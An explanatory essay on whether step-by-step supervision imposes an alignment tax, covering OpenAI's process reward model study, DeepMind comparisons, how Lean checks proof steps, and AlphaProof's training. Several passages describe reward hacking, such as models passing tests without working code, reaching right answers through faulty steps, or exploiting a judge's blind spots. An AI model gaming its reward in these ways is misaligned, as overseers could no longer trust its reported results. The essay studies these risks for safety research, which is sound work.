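# Formal proof checkers as exact step-by-step supervision for theorem-proving AI

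## What is process supervision, and why was it said to cost no capability?

Process supervision trains an AI model by giving feedback on every step of its reasoning. The common alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result. Some AI safety researchers favour process supervision because a model rewarded for sound steps has less to gain from reaching a good-looking result by bad means. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI reported that it also led to more correct answers on mathematics problems, so the safer method did not seem to reduce capability.

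OpenAI's step feedback came from people and from a neural network trained to imitate them, and both make mistakes. Theorem-proving systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Prover write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference against fixed logical rules. Because this check is stricter, formal mathematics is a good place to test OpenAI's claim.

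### How a model learns from reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

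*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces this kind of training and defines its terms in an appendix, *Definitions*. The number is called the reward. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in the current situation. In a mathematics problem, the situation is the question plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. Many set-ups add a value function, a learned estimate of how much more reward the policy will receive from a given situation. For a theorem prover, the value function estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, not whether its steps are correct, since valid steps may still not lead to a complete proof.

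Most current training for reasoning uses outcome supervision. In the usual recipe, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) sets out, the policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each solution, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a nonsensical step in a right solution gets +1.7 and a clever step in a wrong one gets −0.6. The algorithm can sort out which steps mattered only over many attempts, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment.

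Process supervision scores each step of a solution. Having people judge every step of every attempt would be too slow, so researchers usually collect human judgements and train a second neural network to predict them. This network is called a process reward model (PRM). An outcome reward model (ORM) learns instead from labels on the final result.

A model can also exploit a scoring rule by earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most training scores are proxies. For example, passing automatic tests is a proxy for writing code that works, and a model can learn to pass the tests without writing working code. In mathematics, the simplest case is a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

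### The first comparison ended in a tie

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Their most outcome-based model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while their most process-based model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based one.

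The two models differed in how often they reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's correctly answered solutions, compared with 11.4% of the process-based model's. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days. The outcome-based model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered twelve. Twelve is correct, so a check of only the final answer would accept the solution despite the false statement.

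Uesato and colleagues also trained an ORM, using labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions still agreed with human judgements of the individual steps 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. The team suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. Rewarding a policy with such a model, instead of only checking the final answer, reduced the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

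In 2022, process supervision seemed to improve models' reasoning but change their answers little, and the labels cost much more.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same question with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A version of GPT-4, called the generator, wrote the solutions, one step per line.

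Human labellers read these solutions and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in them. Lightman and colleagues report in the 2024 conference version of the paper that, to qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, which is a reasonable standard for human work but far from exact.

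The PRM, also built from GPT-4, reads a solution and gives each step a probability of being correct. The score of the whole solution is the product of these:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.99 each multiply to a score of about 0.90. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18, so a single doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. The product also slightly penalises long solutions, though this hardly mattered in practice, since scoring by the weakest step alone changed the headline result by 0.6 percentage points.

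For the test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the team had held back from training. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest for each problem, and the researchers checked the final answer. The baseline was a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. They repeated the test on recent science and mathematics exams, published too late for the generator to have seen them in training.

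| Method of choosing | MATH subset, 1,860 solutions per problem | Recent exams, 100 solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the ORM even got slightly worse with more solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong one that it mistakenly scores highly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the PRM's lead was equivalent to about an eightfold increase in training compute.

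Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a clean comparison, because the ORM had been trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, and the PRM on a smaller set chosen to be instructive. They therefore ran a second experiment on smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Every reward model was trained on identical solutions, and only the form of feedback differed. Process supervision did better at every amount of data, even against an outcome signal that marked a solution correct only if the large PRM accepted all its steps. Since that signal excludes right answers reached through faulty steps, the remaining difference was that process supervision gave the location of the first mistake, which apparently helps a lot. The experiment also suggests why the DeepMind comparison found the two methods about equal. A small amount of process supervision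 does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and its advantage grows with more step labels.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from total scores is, statistically, not much harder than learning from step scores. The method takes many complete attempts, each with only a total score, and fits step rewards that add up to those totals. These fitted rewards replace the missing step scores. The extra error grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided the data cover the individual situations and moves that the new policy will meet. If that is right, the gap that OpenAI measured comes from the training algorithms in use and could shrink as they improve. But the proof assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. A final-answer check breaks that assumption whenever two errors cancel, because it gives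 full marks to work that contains a bad step. The theorem therefore bears on how fast a model can learn, and much less on the problem of rewarding bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### The policy never learned from the step scores

In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the PRM ranked existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve the generator by reinforcement learning, and left that for later work. The announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), can give the impression that OpenAI trained a problem-solving model on step-by-step rewards, because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

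This matters for the safety claim because that claim is about what a model learns to do, and a filter at the end can discard bad reasoning without making the model less likely to produce it. It also affects how to read the 78%, which comes from choosing among 1,860 attempts and is a poor guide to how often one attempt succeeds.

The earlier DeepMind paper includes a small trial of the missing experiment. Uesato and colleagues trained one policy on the choices of a PRM and another on the choices of an ORM, both starting from a model that had imitated human solutions. The PRM-trained policy had 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty reasoning, while the ORM-trained policy had 12.7% and 3.4%. These differences were small and the raters often disagreed, so neither method was clearly better. The PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so the trial is limited evidence, but it doesn't support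 the idea that step rewards make a better policy.

### What OpenAI measured and what it argued

The safety case for process supervision predates these experiments. The research organisation Ought argued in a 2022 essay that if developers train a system on outcomes, a capable enough system will find ways to make the outcomes look good, by corrupting the measurement if that is easiest. Judging each step on its merits removes that incentive. However, Ought conceded in *The spectrum* (2022) that one could almost always do better on any single metric by training on the outcome directly, and noted that outcome-trained systems had prevailed in vision and language processing.

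Researchers call the capability lost by making a system safer an alignment tax. They worry that a company under competitive pressure may not accept that loss. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports a clear example, in which reasoning models were trained further on safety data. The models produced less harmful output but became less accurate on three reasoning benchmarks, and the training data that improved safety more also reduced accuracy more.

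In 2023, OpenAI argued that process supervision directly rewards the model for reasoning that people endorse, and tends to make that reasoning easier to follow. Outcome supervision may reward a process that nobody would endorse. Process supervision had also proved more accurate, so OpenAI said it carried "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain".

An experiment supports the accuracy claim in that sentence, but only an argument supports the safety claim. The researchers did not measure whether a model became more honest, less prone to reward hacking or easier to oversee. The headline figure doesn't measure whether the reasoning was valid either, because they graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. By that definition the OpenAI result shows neither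 a positive nor a negative tax, because it compares two ways of building a judge and involves no safety training. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, uses a broader definition that also counts developers' time and extra computation. That definition would include the work of producing 800,000 human labels, when a program could have graded the final answers with very little time or computation.

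*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* disputes this argument, objecting that every visible step is itself the outcome of a hidden computation. Supervising the written steps is then outcome supervision at a finer grain, and one can only hope that nothing else important happens inside the model. The essay also predicts that process supervision would greatly reduce the capability of systems advanced enough to be dangerous. That prediction assumes a particular design of future AI, and the essay acknowledges that it may not hold for language models. Uesato and colleagues had already made a milder version of the objection, that written reasoning need not represent what the network computes.

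These points do not refute the safety argument. Training on sound steps removes one bad incentive, the reward for reaching a right answer through unsound reasoning, provided that the judge can distinguish sound steps from unsound ones.

### Replacing the human judge with a proof checker

The 2023 method is weakest at meeting that condition. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* accepted a solution that counted five ways to swap a coloured ball when there were ten. Such models also depend heavily on the quality of their labels. When *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of the PRM800K labels at random, the performance of a standard PRM fell sharply. A policy trained hard against a judge that misses certain errors may learn to make those errors.

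Both teams used human labellers because they knew of no dependable way for a program to check a reasoning step in ordinary language. A program can dependably check the steps of a proof written in Lean. Exact process supervision is step feedback that a program computes from fixed logical rules, with no learned model predicting it. It removes both the labellers' mistakes and the PRM's mistakes from the signal. Does the claim of a negative alignment tax hold up better with exact process supervision than it did with human labels?

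Capability here means the number of problems a system solves for a given amount of computation and human work. Safety means that invalid work earns no reward, that people can inspect the reasoning, and that any good habits the model learns carry over to tasks without a checker.

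## What exactly does Lean check at each step?

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular proof-checking language among mathematicians. Others include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Taylor's main reason for using Lean is its library, Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of checked mathematics. Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate study, and a new proof can cite any theorem in it.

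### A short proof, one tactic at a time

People usually write a Lean proof as a list of commands called tactics. Each tactic works on a goal, which consists of a statement that still needs a proof and the facts available for proving it. According to *Tactic Proofs* in The Lean Language Reference, a tactic either replaces its goal with new goals (possibly none) or fails. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

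Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial, begins with a very small example. Given that p is true and q is true, it proves "p and (q and p)":

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line states the theorem. The symbol ∧ means "and", and `hp` and `hq` are names for the assumed proofs of p and q. The tactics come after the word `by`.

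`And.intro` is the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B make a proof of "A and B". The tactic `apply` matches a rule's conclusion to the goal and leaves the rule's premises as new goals. The tactic `exact` closes a goal by supplying a proof of it. While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof object, a complete record of the proof in Lean's internal language. Each question mark in the table is a gap in that object, and each gap corresponds to an open goal.

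| Tactic | Goal before | Goals left afterwards | Proof object so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | p ∧ (q ∧ p) | p, and q ∧ p | ⟨?, ?⟩ |
| `exact hp` | p | q ∧ p | ⟨hp, ?⟩ |
| `apply And.intro` | q ∧ p | q, and p | ⟨hp, ⟨?, ?⟩⟩ |
| `exact hq` | q | p | ⟨hp, ⟨hq, ?⟩⟩ |
| `exact hp` | p | none | ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩ |

If the second tactic had been `exact hq`, Lean would have reported an error at that line, because the goal there is p and `hq` proves q.

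The tutorial also gives a two-tactic version of this proof, which produces the same proof object. A "step" in Lean is whatever one tactic does, and tactics vary widely in how much they do. `exact` supplies a single piece of the proof. `simp` repeatedly rewrites an expression using known identities, and it proves (x + 0) × (0 + y × 1 + z × 0) = x × y in one step. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference*, `grind` combines reasoning about equations, case analysis and several specialised solvers. The number of steps that get a verdict therefore depends on how the author wrote the proof, much as it depended on line breaks in OpenAI's experiment.

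### The elaborator runs the tactics and the kernel checks the result

Two parts of Lean do the checking. The first is the elaborator, which translates what people write into Lean's internal language. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes running tactics as part of that translation. The elaborator also records the goals at each point and reports errors. For a theorem, it outputs the finished proof object, which Lean's documentation calls a proof term. Lean prints the example's proof term as `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`.

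The kernel is a much smaller program that checks this object. Every piece of data in Lean has a type. The number 5, for instance, has the type of natural numbers. Lean also treats a statement as a type, whose members are the statement's proofs, so checking a proof is the same operation as checking that a piece of data has its declared type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, explains that the kernel works out the type of the proof object and compares it with the stated theorem.

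In the example, `hq` has type q and `hp` has type p, so the inner pair ⟨hq, hp⟩ has type q ∧ p. Putting `hp` in front gives an outer pair of type p ∧ (q ∧ p). The `fun` part makes the whole object a function that takes any two statements p and q, with a proof of each, and returns the outer pair. The type of the whole object is therefore "for all p and q, if p and if q, then p ∧ (q ∧ p)". This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts it.

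The kernel can evaluate expressions when it compares them. It treats 2 + 3 and 5 as the same because 2 + 3 evaluates to 5, so the rule that everything equals itself is enough to prove 2 + 3 = 5.

The kernel checks only the object that a tactic builds, so the tactic itself can search, guess or call an outside solver. If a faulty tactic built ⟨hp, hq, hq⟩ in the example, the kernel would reject it because it contains a proof of q where the theorem needs a proof of p. According to an older edition of Lean's manual, a block of tactics can in principle report success but produce an object that fails the kernel's check. The Lean Language Reference says that a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message.

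"Every step is verified" can mean that the elaborator ran each tactic without an error during the proof, or that the kernel accepted the finished proof term that the tactics built. The elaborator is a large program that users can extend with their own tactics. A bug in it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem, but it can make the elaborator report the wrong result for a step.

Mathematicians who only want finished theorems can ignore the difference between the elaborator's checks and the kernel's, because the kernel's acceptance of a finished proof covers every step. The difference matters more for process supervision, where feedback on single steps is most useful when an attempt fails. A failed attempt leaves no complete proof for the kernel to check, so feedback on its steps normally comes from the elaborator alone.

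Kim and Yun (2026) use these verdicts to train a model in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. They count a tactic as verified if Lean's error log doesn't mention it, and they call such a step "locally sound". The word "locally" is necessary because a tactic can close its goal even when the theorem is false. Suppose a theorem `foo` states that 2 = 3, and its whole proof is the tactic `exact foo`. The theorem's own name is available while the tactics run, because legitimate proofs by recursion need it, so the tactic matches the goal and closes it.

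The proof's only step runs without an error even though the argument is circular, and Lean rejects the proof only afterwards. The kernel's language doesn't allow unrestricted recursion, so the elaborator has to translate the theorem's reference to itself into a form that provably terminates, which it can't do here.

### Axioms and the placeholder `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's *Axioms* lists three that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes related objects equal when mathematicians group them together, as clock arithmetic does with 1 and 13. The documentation describes them as known to be consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them.

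Anyone can add further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are true or consistent. The documentation gives an example that declares a false statement as an axiom and uses it to prove 2 = 5 in one line. The kernel accepts the proof because 2 = 5 does follow from that axiom. Users can guard against this with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including indirectly through other theorems. Some entries have no mathematical content and only mark that Lean's compiler did part of the calculation, in which case the proof depends on the correctness of the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

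The tactic `sorry` also relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement, true or false. People use `sorry` as a placeholder so that they can sketch a long proof and fill in the hard parts later. Lean prints a warning wherever someone uses `sorry`, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still shows its check marks beside a theorem that depends on another theorem with a `sorry` in it. Confirming that a proof is complete therefore requires the list of axioms it uses as well as the kernel's acceptance.

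`sorry` also lets the kernel check an unfinished proof. After the first three tactics in the example, two goals are open. Closing both with `sorry` produces the object ⟨hp, ⟨sorry, sorry⟩⟩, which the kernel can check. If the kernel accepts it, the steps so far fit together, but the gaps may still be impossible to fill.

### A valid step can ruin the attempt

Suppose that a model has to prove this goal, where ∨ means "or":

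2 = 3 ∨ 2 = 2

The statement is true because 2 = 2. The tactic `right` selects the right-hand side, which leaves the goal 2 = 2. The tactic `rfl` then proves this goal by the rule that everything equals itself.

Suppose the model writes `left` instead. Lean accepts it without an error, and the new goal is 2 = 3. This goal has no valid proof, so the model can close it only with `sorry` or a false axiom. The attempt fails unless the model undoes the step.

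Lean was still right to accept `left`. Imperial College London's course notes on *left* explain that the tactic applies the theorem "P implies P or Q". Tactics usually work backwards from a goal to something that would be enough to prove it, and a proof of 2 = 3 would be enough to prove "2 = 3 or 2 = 2". A tutorial from Lovett Software warns learners about the same mistake in proving that Q implies "P or Q", where `left` leads to an impossible goal and `right` leads to an easy one.

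Lean checks whether a step is valid, meaning that any proof of the new goals would give a proof of the old one. It doesn't check whether the step is useful, meaning that it brings the prover closer to a complete proof. A step can be useful only if the new goals have proofs.

Steps that ruin a proof can be harder to spot than this one. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 gives the example of `generalize`, which replaces an expression with a variable. Applied to the goal 2 + 3 = 5, it can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x, leaving the goal 2 + x = 5. Proving this for every x would prove the original goal, but the equation is false unless x is 3.

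The number of open goals is a poor measure of progress, because closing one goal can make another unprovable when the two share an unknown. Suppose the goal is x ≤ w and the available facts are x ≤ y, y ≤ w and x ≤ v. A natural first step is to look for a number between x and w, which leaves two goals, x ≤ ? and ? ≤ w, where ? is the same unknown. The fact x ≤ v closes the first goal but sets the unknown to v, so the remaining goal becomes v ≤ w, which doesn't follow from the available facts. Using x ≤ y would have left y ≤ w, which can be closed in one step because it is already an available fact.

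Some valid steps do nothing. `skip` succeeds without changing the goal, and `try` succeeds even if the tactic inside it fails. A prover can also run ten tactics to prove a fact it never uses. The kernel accepts a finished proof that contains such steps, so a finished proof shows that no step made it impossible to finish, but not that every step was needed. Until a proof is finished, a prover can usually only estimate whether a step was useful, which it does with the value function.

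A Lean statement is faithful if it says what the original theorem says, and checking the proof steps does not test this. Suppose someone wanted to prove "2 = 3 and 2 = 2", which is false, but typed ∨ (or) instead of ∧ (and). The tactics `right` and `rfl` would prove the typed statement, and Lean would report no problem, because nothing in the file records what the person meant. The Lean Language Reference accordingly treats whether a theorem has a valid proof as separate from what its statement means. Such mistakes also occur in real theorems, where they are much harder to see.

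### What "exact" means

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, provided that the software and the computer work correctly. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that some soundness bugs got into the kernel of Lean 4, the current version, and independent kernels exist partly to catch such errors. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that users also have to trust the operating system and the hardware.

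If Lean accepts a finished proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, but when Lean rejects a tactic, the mathematics behind it may still be correct. The model may have misspelled the name of a theorem, or the tactic may have searched for a proof and found none. For example, the tactic `assumption` looks for the goal among the available facts, so it fails on the goal 2 = 2 when no facts are available, even though `rfl` proves that goal immediately. Kim and Yun also gave Lean a 15-second limit in their training runs, so a correct proof that took longer to check would have counted as a failure.

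For safety, rejecting a good proof is a better error than accepting a bad one. A model that loses reward for some good proofs may learn more slowly, or learn to favor proofs that Lean can process quickly, but it doesn't learn that bad proofs earn reward.

A PRM can score a false step too high or a sound step too low. It may give a probability of 0.95 to a false step in a familiar style, and the score alone doesn't distinguish that step from a sound one with the same score. Small doubts also compound when the scores are multiplied, so 1,000 steps at 0.999 each get a total score of only about 0.37. Kernel-checked steps combine without this loss, so a proof with 1,000 tactics is as reliable as one with five, given the same axioms and software.

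But a PRM can judge more than validity. It can score reasoning in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, and with suitable labels it can learn to predict whether a step is useful. Such a model could give `left` a low score in the example above, because `left` leaves the goal 2 = 3, which is false. The elaborator accepts `left` and any valid tactic the prover then tries on 2 = 3.

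## How does AlphaProof learn from Lean's verdicts?

AlphaProof is a theorem prover from Google DeepMind that builds Lean proofs one tactic at a time. Its design comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team turned theorem proving into a similar game, with Lean enforcing the rules.

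### Lean as the rules of a game

A position in this game consists of the open goals and the facts available for each, which Lean displays to a user in the middle of a proof. A neural network reads the position as text and writes a move, which is one tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the next position. The game ends when no goals remain or the attempt uses up its computing budget.

Lean rejects an illegal tactic immediately. To be legal, a tactic must run without an error and not use `sorry`, and the partial proof object must pass a type check. For the type check, AlphaProof fills the gaps in the object with a private axiom that works like `sorry`. AlphaProof therefore tests each tactic more strictly than Kim and Yun did, since they relied only on Lean's error log.

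Some sound tactics also fail because the team limited how long each one may run and how large numbers may grow, to prevent runaway calculations.

### From human proofs to 80 million problems

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and two outputs. The policy writes six candidate tactics for a position, and the value function estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

The network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The team kept all Lean code out of this data so that the network couldn't memorise formal proofs of the test problems. The network then learned Lean from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a position in a proof with the tactic that a human author used there. The team also used these proofs to begin training the value function, because a finished proof shows how many steps remained at each position.

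Reinforcement learning needs far more problems than people have written in Lean. AlphaZero could start every game of chess from the same board, but a prover needs a new theorem each time. The team therefore used autoformalisation, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. For this they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google language model, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand.

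To get more examples, the AlphaProof team had the translation model translate problems that already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof, running on a small computing budget, then tried to prove each translation equivalent to the correct version. The translations it proved equivalent became new training examples, and the collection grew to about 70,000.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, its translation was correct 60% of the time. A mistranslated problem can still be used in training, because it is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Mistranslations matter much more to someone who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true.

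A scheduling program then assigns the statements to AlphaProof. Half the time it assigns a proof and half the time a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation. It gives priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others. A statement that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth of the normal priority, and the program never reassigns one that AlphaProof has disproved. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 search steps. Each recent failure raises the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000.

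### The reward counts tactics

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof of five tactics in a row scores −5. The return from a position is the total reward from there to the end of the proof, and the value function learns to predict it.

Many tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof then counts only the longest branch. If a tactic turns a goal s into subgoals s₁ to sₙ, the return is

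G(s) = −1 + min(G(s₁), …, G(sₙ))

Suppose one way of splitting a goal leaves subgoals that need three and eight more tactics. The return is −1 − 8 = −9, counting the split itself and the longer branch. Another split leaves subgoals that need five and six, so it takes the same number of tactics in total, but its return is −7. Hubert and colleagues considered adding up the branches' returns, but chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which presents an open-source prover modelled on AlphaProof, describes the same reward as minus the depth of the proof tree.

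A proof that is short by this measure can still be hard to follow, because one tactic can do a lot. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad has only two main tactics, and the second, an automatic inequality solver called `nlinarith`, finishes the proof by itself.

The reward doesn't remove every useless step either. The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper includes a proof about an integral with a separate branch for the case in which there are no real numbers. Lean accepts this unnecessary case, and it lowers the reward only slightly, because the extra branch is short and only the longest branch counts. Kripner and Straka wrote a program that removes redundant tactics from NanoProof's proofs. In one training run, it simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic.

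### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof searches a tree of positions instead of simply playing the tactic its policy ranks highest. The theorem is the root, and legal tactics are the branches. Each search step follows promising tactics from the root to a position it hasn't yet expanded. The policy then generates six tactics for that position, Lean discards the illegal ones, and the value function estimates the remaining distance to a proof. The search uses that estimate to update every position along the path.

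At each position on the way down, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) estimates how close tactic a brings the proof to completion. If an estimated d tactics remain, Q is 0.99 to the power d − 1, which is 0.96 for five remaining tactics and 0.83 for twenty. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. N counts visits to all tactics at this position, n(a) counts visits to tactic a, and c is a weight that grows as visits accumulate.

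P(a) comes from the policy's probability for the tactic, but the published settings make it nearly equal across tactics. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus only about 2% larger than one with a probability of 0.005. The policy therefore affects the search mainly by determining which six tactics are available, while their ranking depends almost entirely on the value function and the visit counts.

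When a tactic splits the goal, the search works first on the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, instead of the easiest-looking option, as it does elsewhere. This makes sense because if one subgoal is impossible, any work on the others is wasted. Goals that share an unknown can't be handled separately, so NanoProof merges them.

Unlike a chess player, a prover can take back a move. AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any position in it. If it applies `left` to the goal "2 = 3 or 2 = 2", it wastes some search steps trying to prove 2 = 3, but it can still go back and apply `right`.

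When the search finds a complete proof, the standard Lean program checks it again from scratch as a separate file. Another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, because the search's own helper axioms could prove anything if they ended up in a finished proof. The program that connected Kripner and Straka's prover to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they also recheck every proof as a standalone file.

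### Only finished proofs train the network

AlphaProof discards its failed attempts. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted and from human examples in Mathlib, which make up one-tenth of the mix. Training makes the policy more likely to write the tactics in those proofs, and it moves the value function's estimates towards the actual number of tactics left in the proof.

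Lean's rejections keep tactics out of the search tree but never become training examples, so no part of the update makes a tactic less likely because Lean rejected it. The one-point penalty for each tactic affects the policy only indirectly. It trains the value function, which steers the search towards shorter proofs, and the policy then learns to imitate what the search finds.

AlphaProof is only partly an example of process supervision. Lean gives exact feedback on every step during the search, but whether a step becomes training data depends on whether the whole attempt succeeded, as in outcome supervision. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the typical reward in theorem proving is a yes-or-no signal on completed proofs, and AlphaProof's policy in effect learns from such a signal.

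But every step in a proof that Lean accepts is valid, which isn't guaranteed for a solution with the right final answer. AlphaProof therefore never learns to imitate invalid steps, though it can still learn to imitate useless ones, like the detour about the real numbers.

### What a wrong value estimate can do

Lean's verdict on a step is exact, but the value function's estimate of progress can be badly wrong. If the function rates a dead end as nearly finished, the search uses its budget there. If it rates the only workable tactic as hopeless, the budget may run out before the search returns to that tactic. The bonus for rarely tried tactics makes the search less likely to miss it, but with a limited budget it still can.

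One reason to expect such mistakes is that the value function doesn't train on failed attempts, so it never trains on a position marked as a dead end. It learns to estimate how long a proof is when one exists, which doesn't prepare it well to judge a goal that has no proof, such as 2 = 3.

A bad value estimate can also keep the search from generating the tactic it needs. If the first six tactics at a position don't include the right one, the published settings allow another six only after about 2,150 visits. The position may never get that many if the value function steers the search elsewhere.

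None of these errors can make an invalid proof count, because the value function doesn't check proofs. When OpenAI's PRM scored a false step too highly, a wrong solution could be ranked first. In AlphaProof, the same mistake sends the search to a bad position, but Lean still rejects any invalid proof found there.

This also removes most of the incentive for reward hacking against the learned part of the system. If the policy started generating tactics that led to positions the value function overrates, the search would explore those positions more. But unless they led to accepted proofs, they would produce no training data, so training would not reinforce those tactics.

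The value function can't make AlphaProof accept an invalid proof, provided that Lean and the final check work correctly, but it can limit what AlphaProof learns. The network learns nothing from a problem that the search never solves, and after eight failures the scheduler cuts that problem's priority to a tenth of normal. A blind spot in the value function could therefore last a long time.

A prover may not need a learned value function. Kripner and Straka point to BFS-Prover, a Lean prover that doesn't have one. Its developers argue that a simpler search can do better in their setting. It is an open question whether that holds for a system built like AlphaProof.

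### Training on a single hard problem

When search alone fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can keep learning on that problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Another program makes small mechanical changes to the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants.

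A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem, using the same loop as before. It can solve some of the easier variants early on, and the policy learns from those proofs which tactics suit this kind of problem. Training stops once the copy proves the original problem.

This is practical because Lean can check proofs exactly, even for hundreds of thousands of newly invented problems that have no answer key. A false or irrelevant variant wastes some computation, but it doesn't teach the network a false proof.

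Three days after DeepMind announced AlphaProof, Jason Rute suggested in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that reinforcement learning on a single problem might be better than a longer search. It lets many separate searches share what they find, which could make it more efficient when a system spends hours or days on one problem. He knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that had used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

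### Benchmark results and their cost

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts had written in Lean. miniF2F contains school competition problems; formal-imo contains 258 non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO); and the third set contains 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They measure computation in time on TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks.

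| Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
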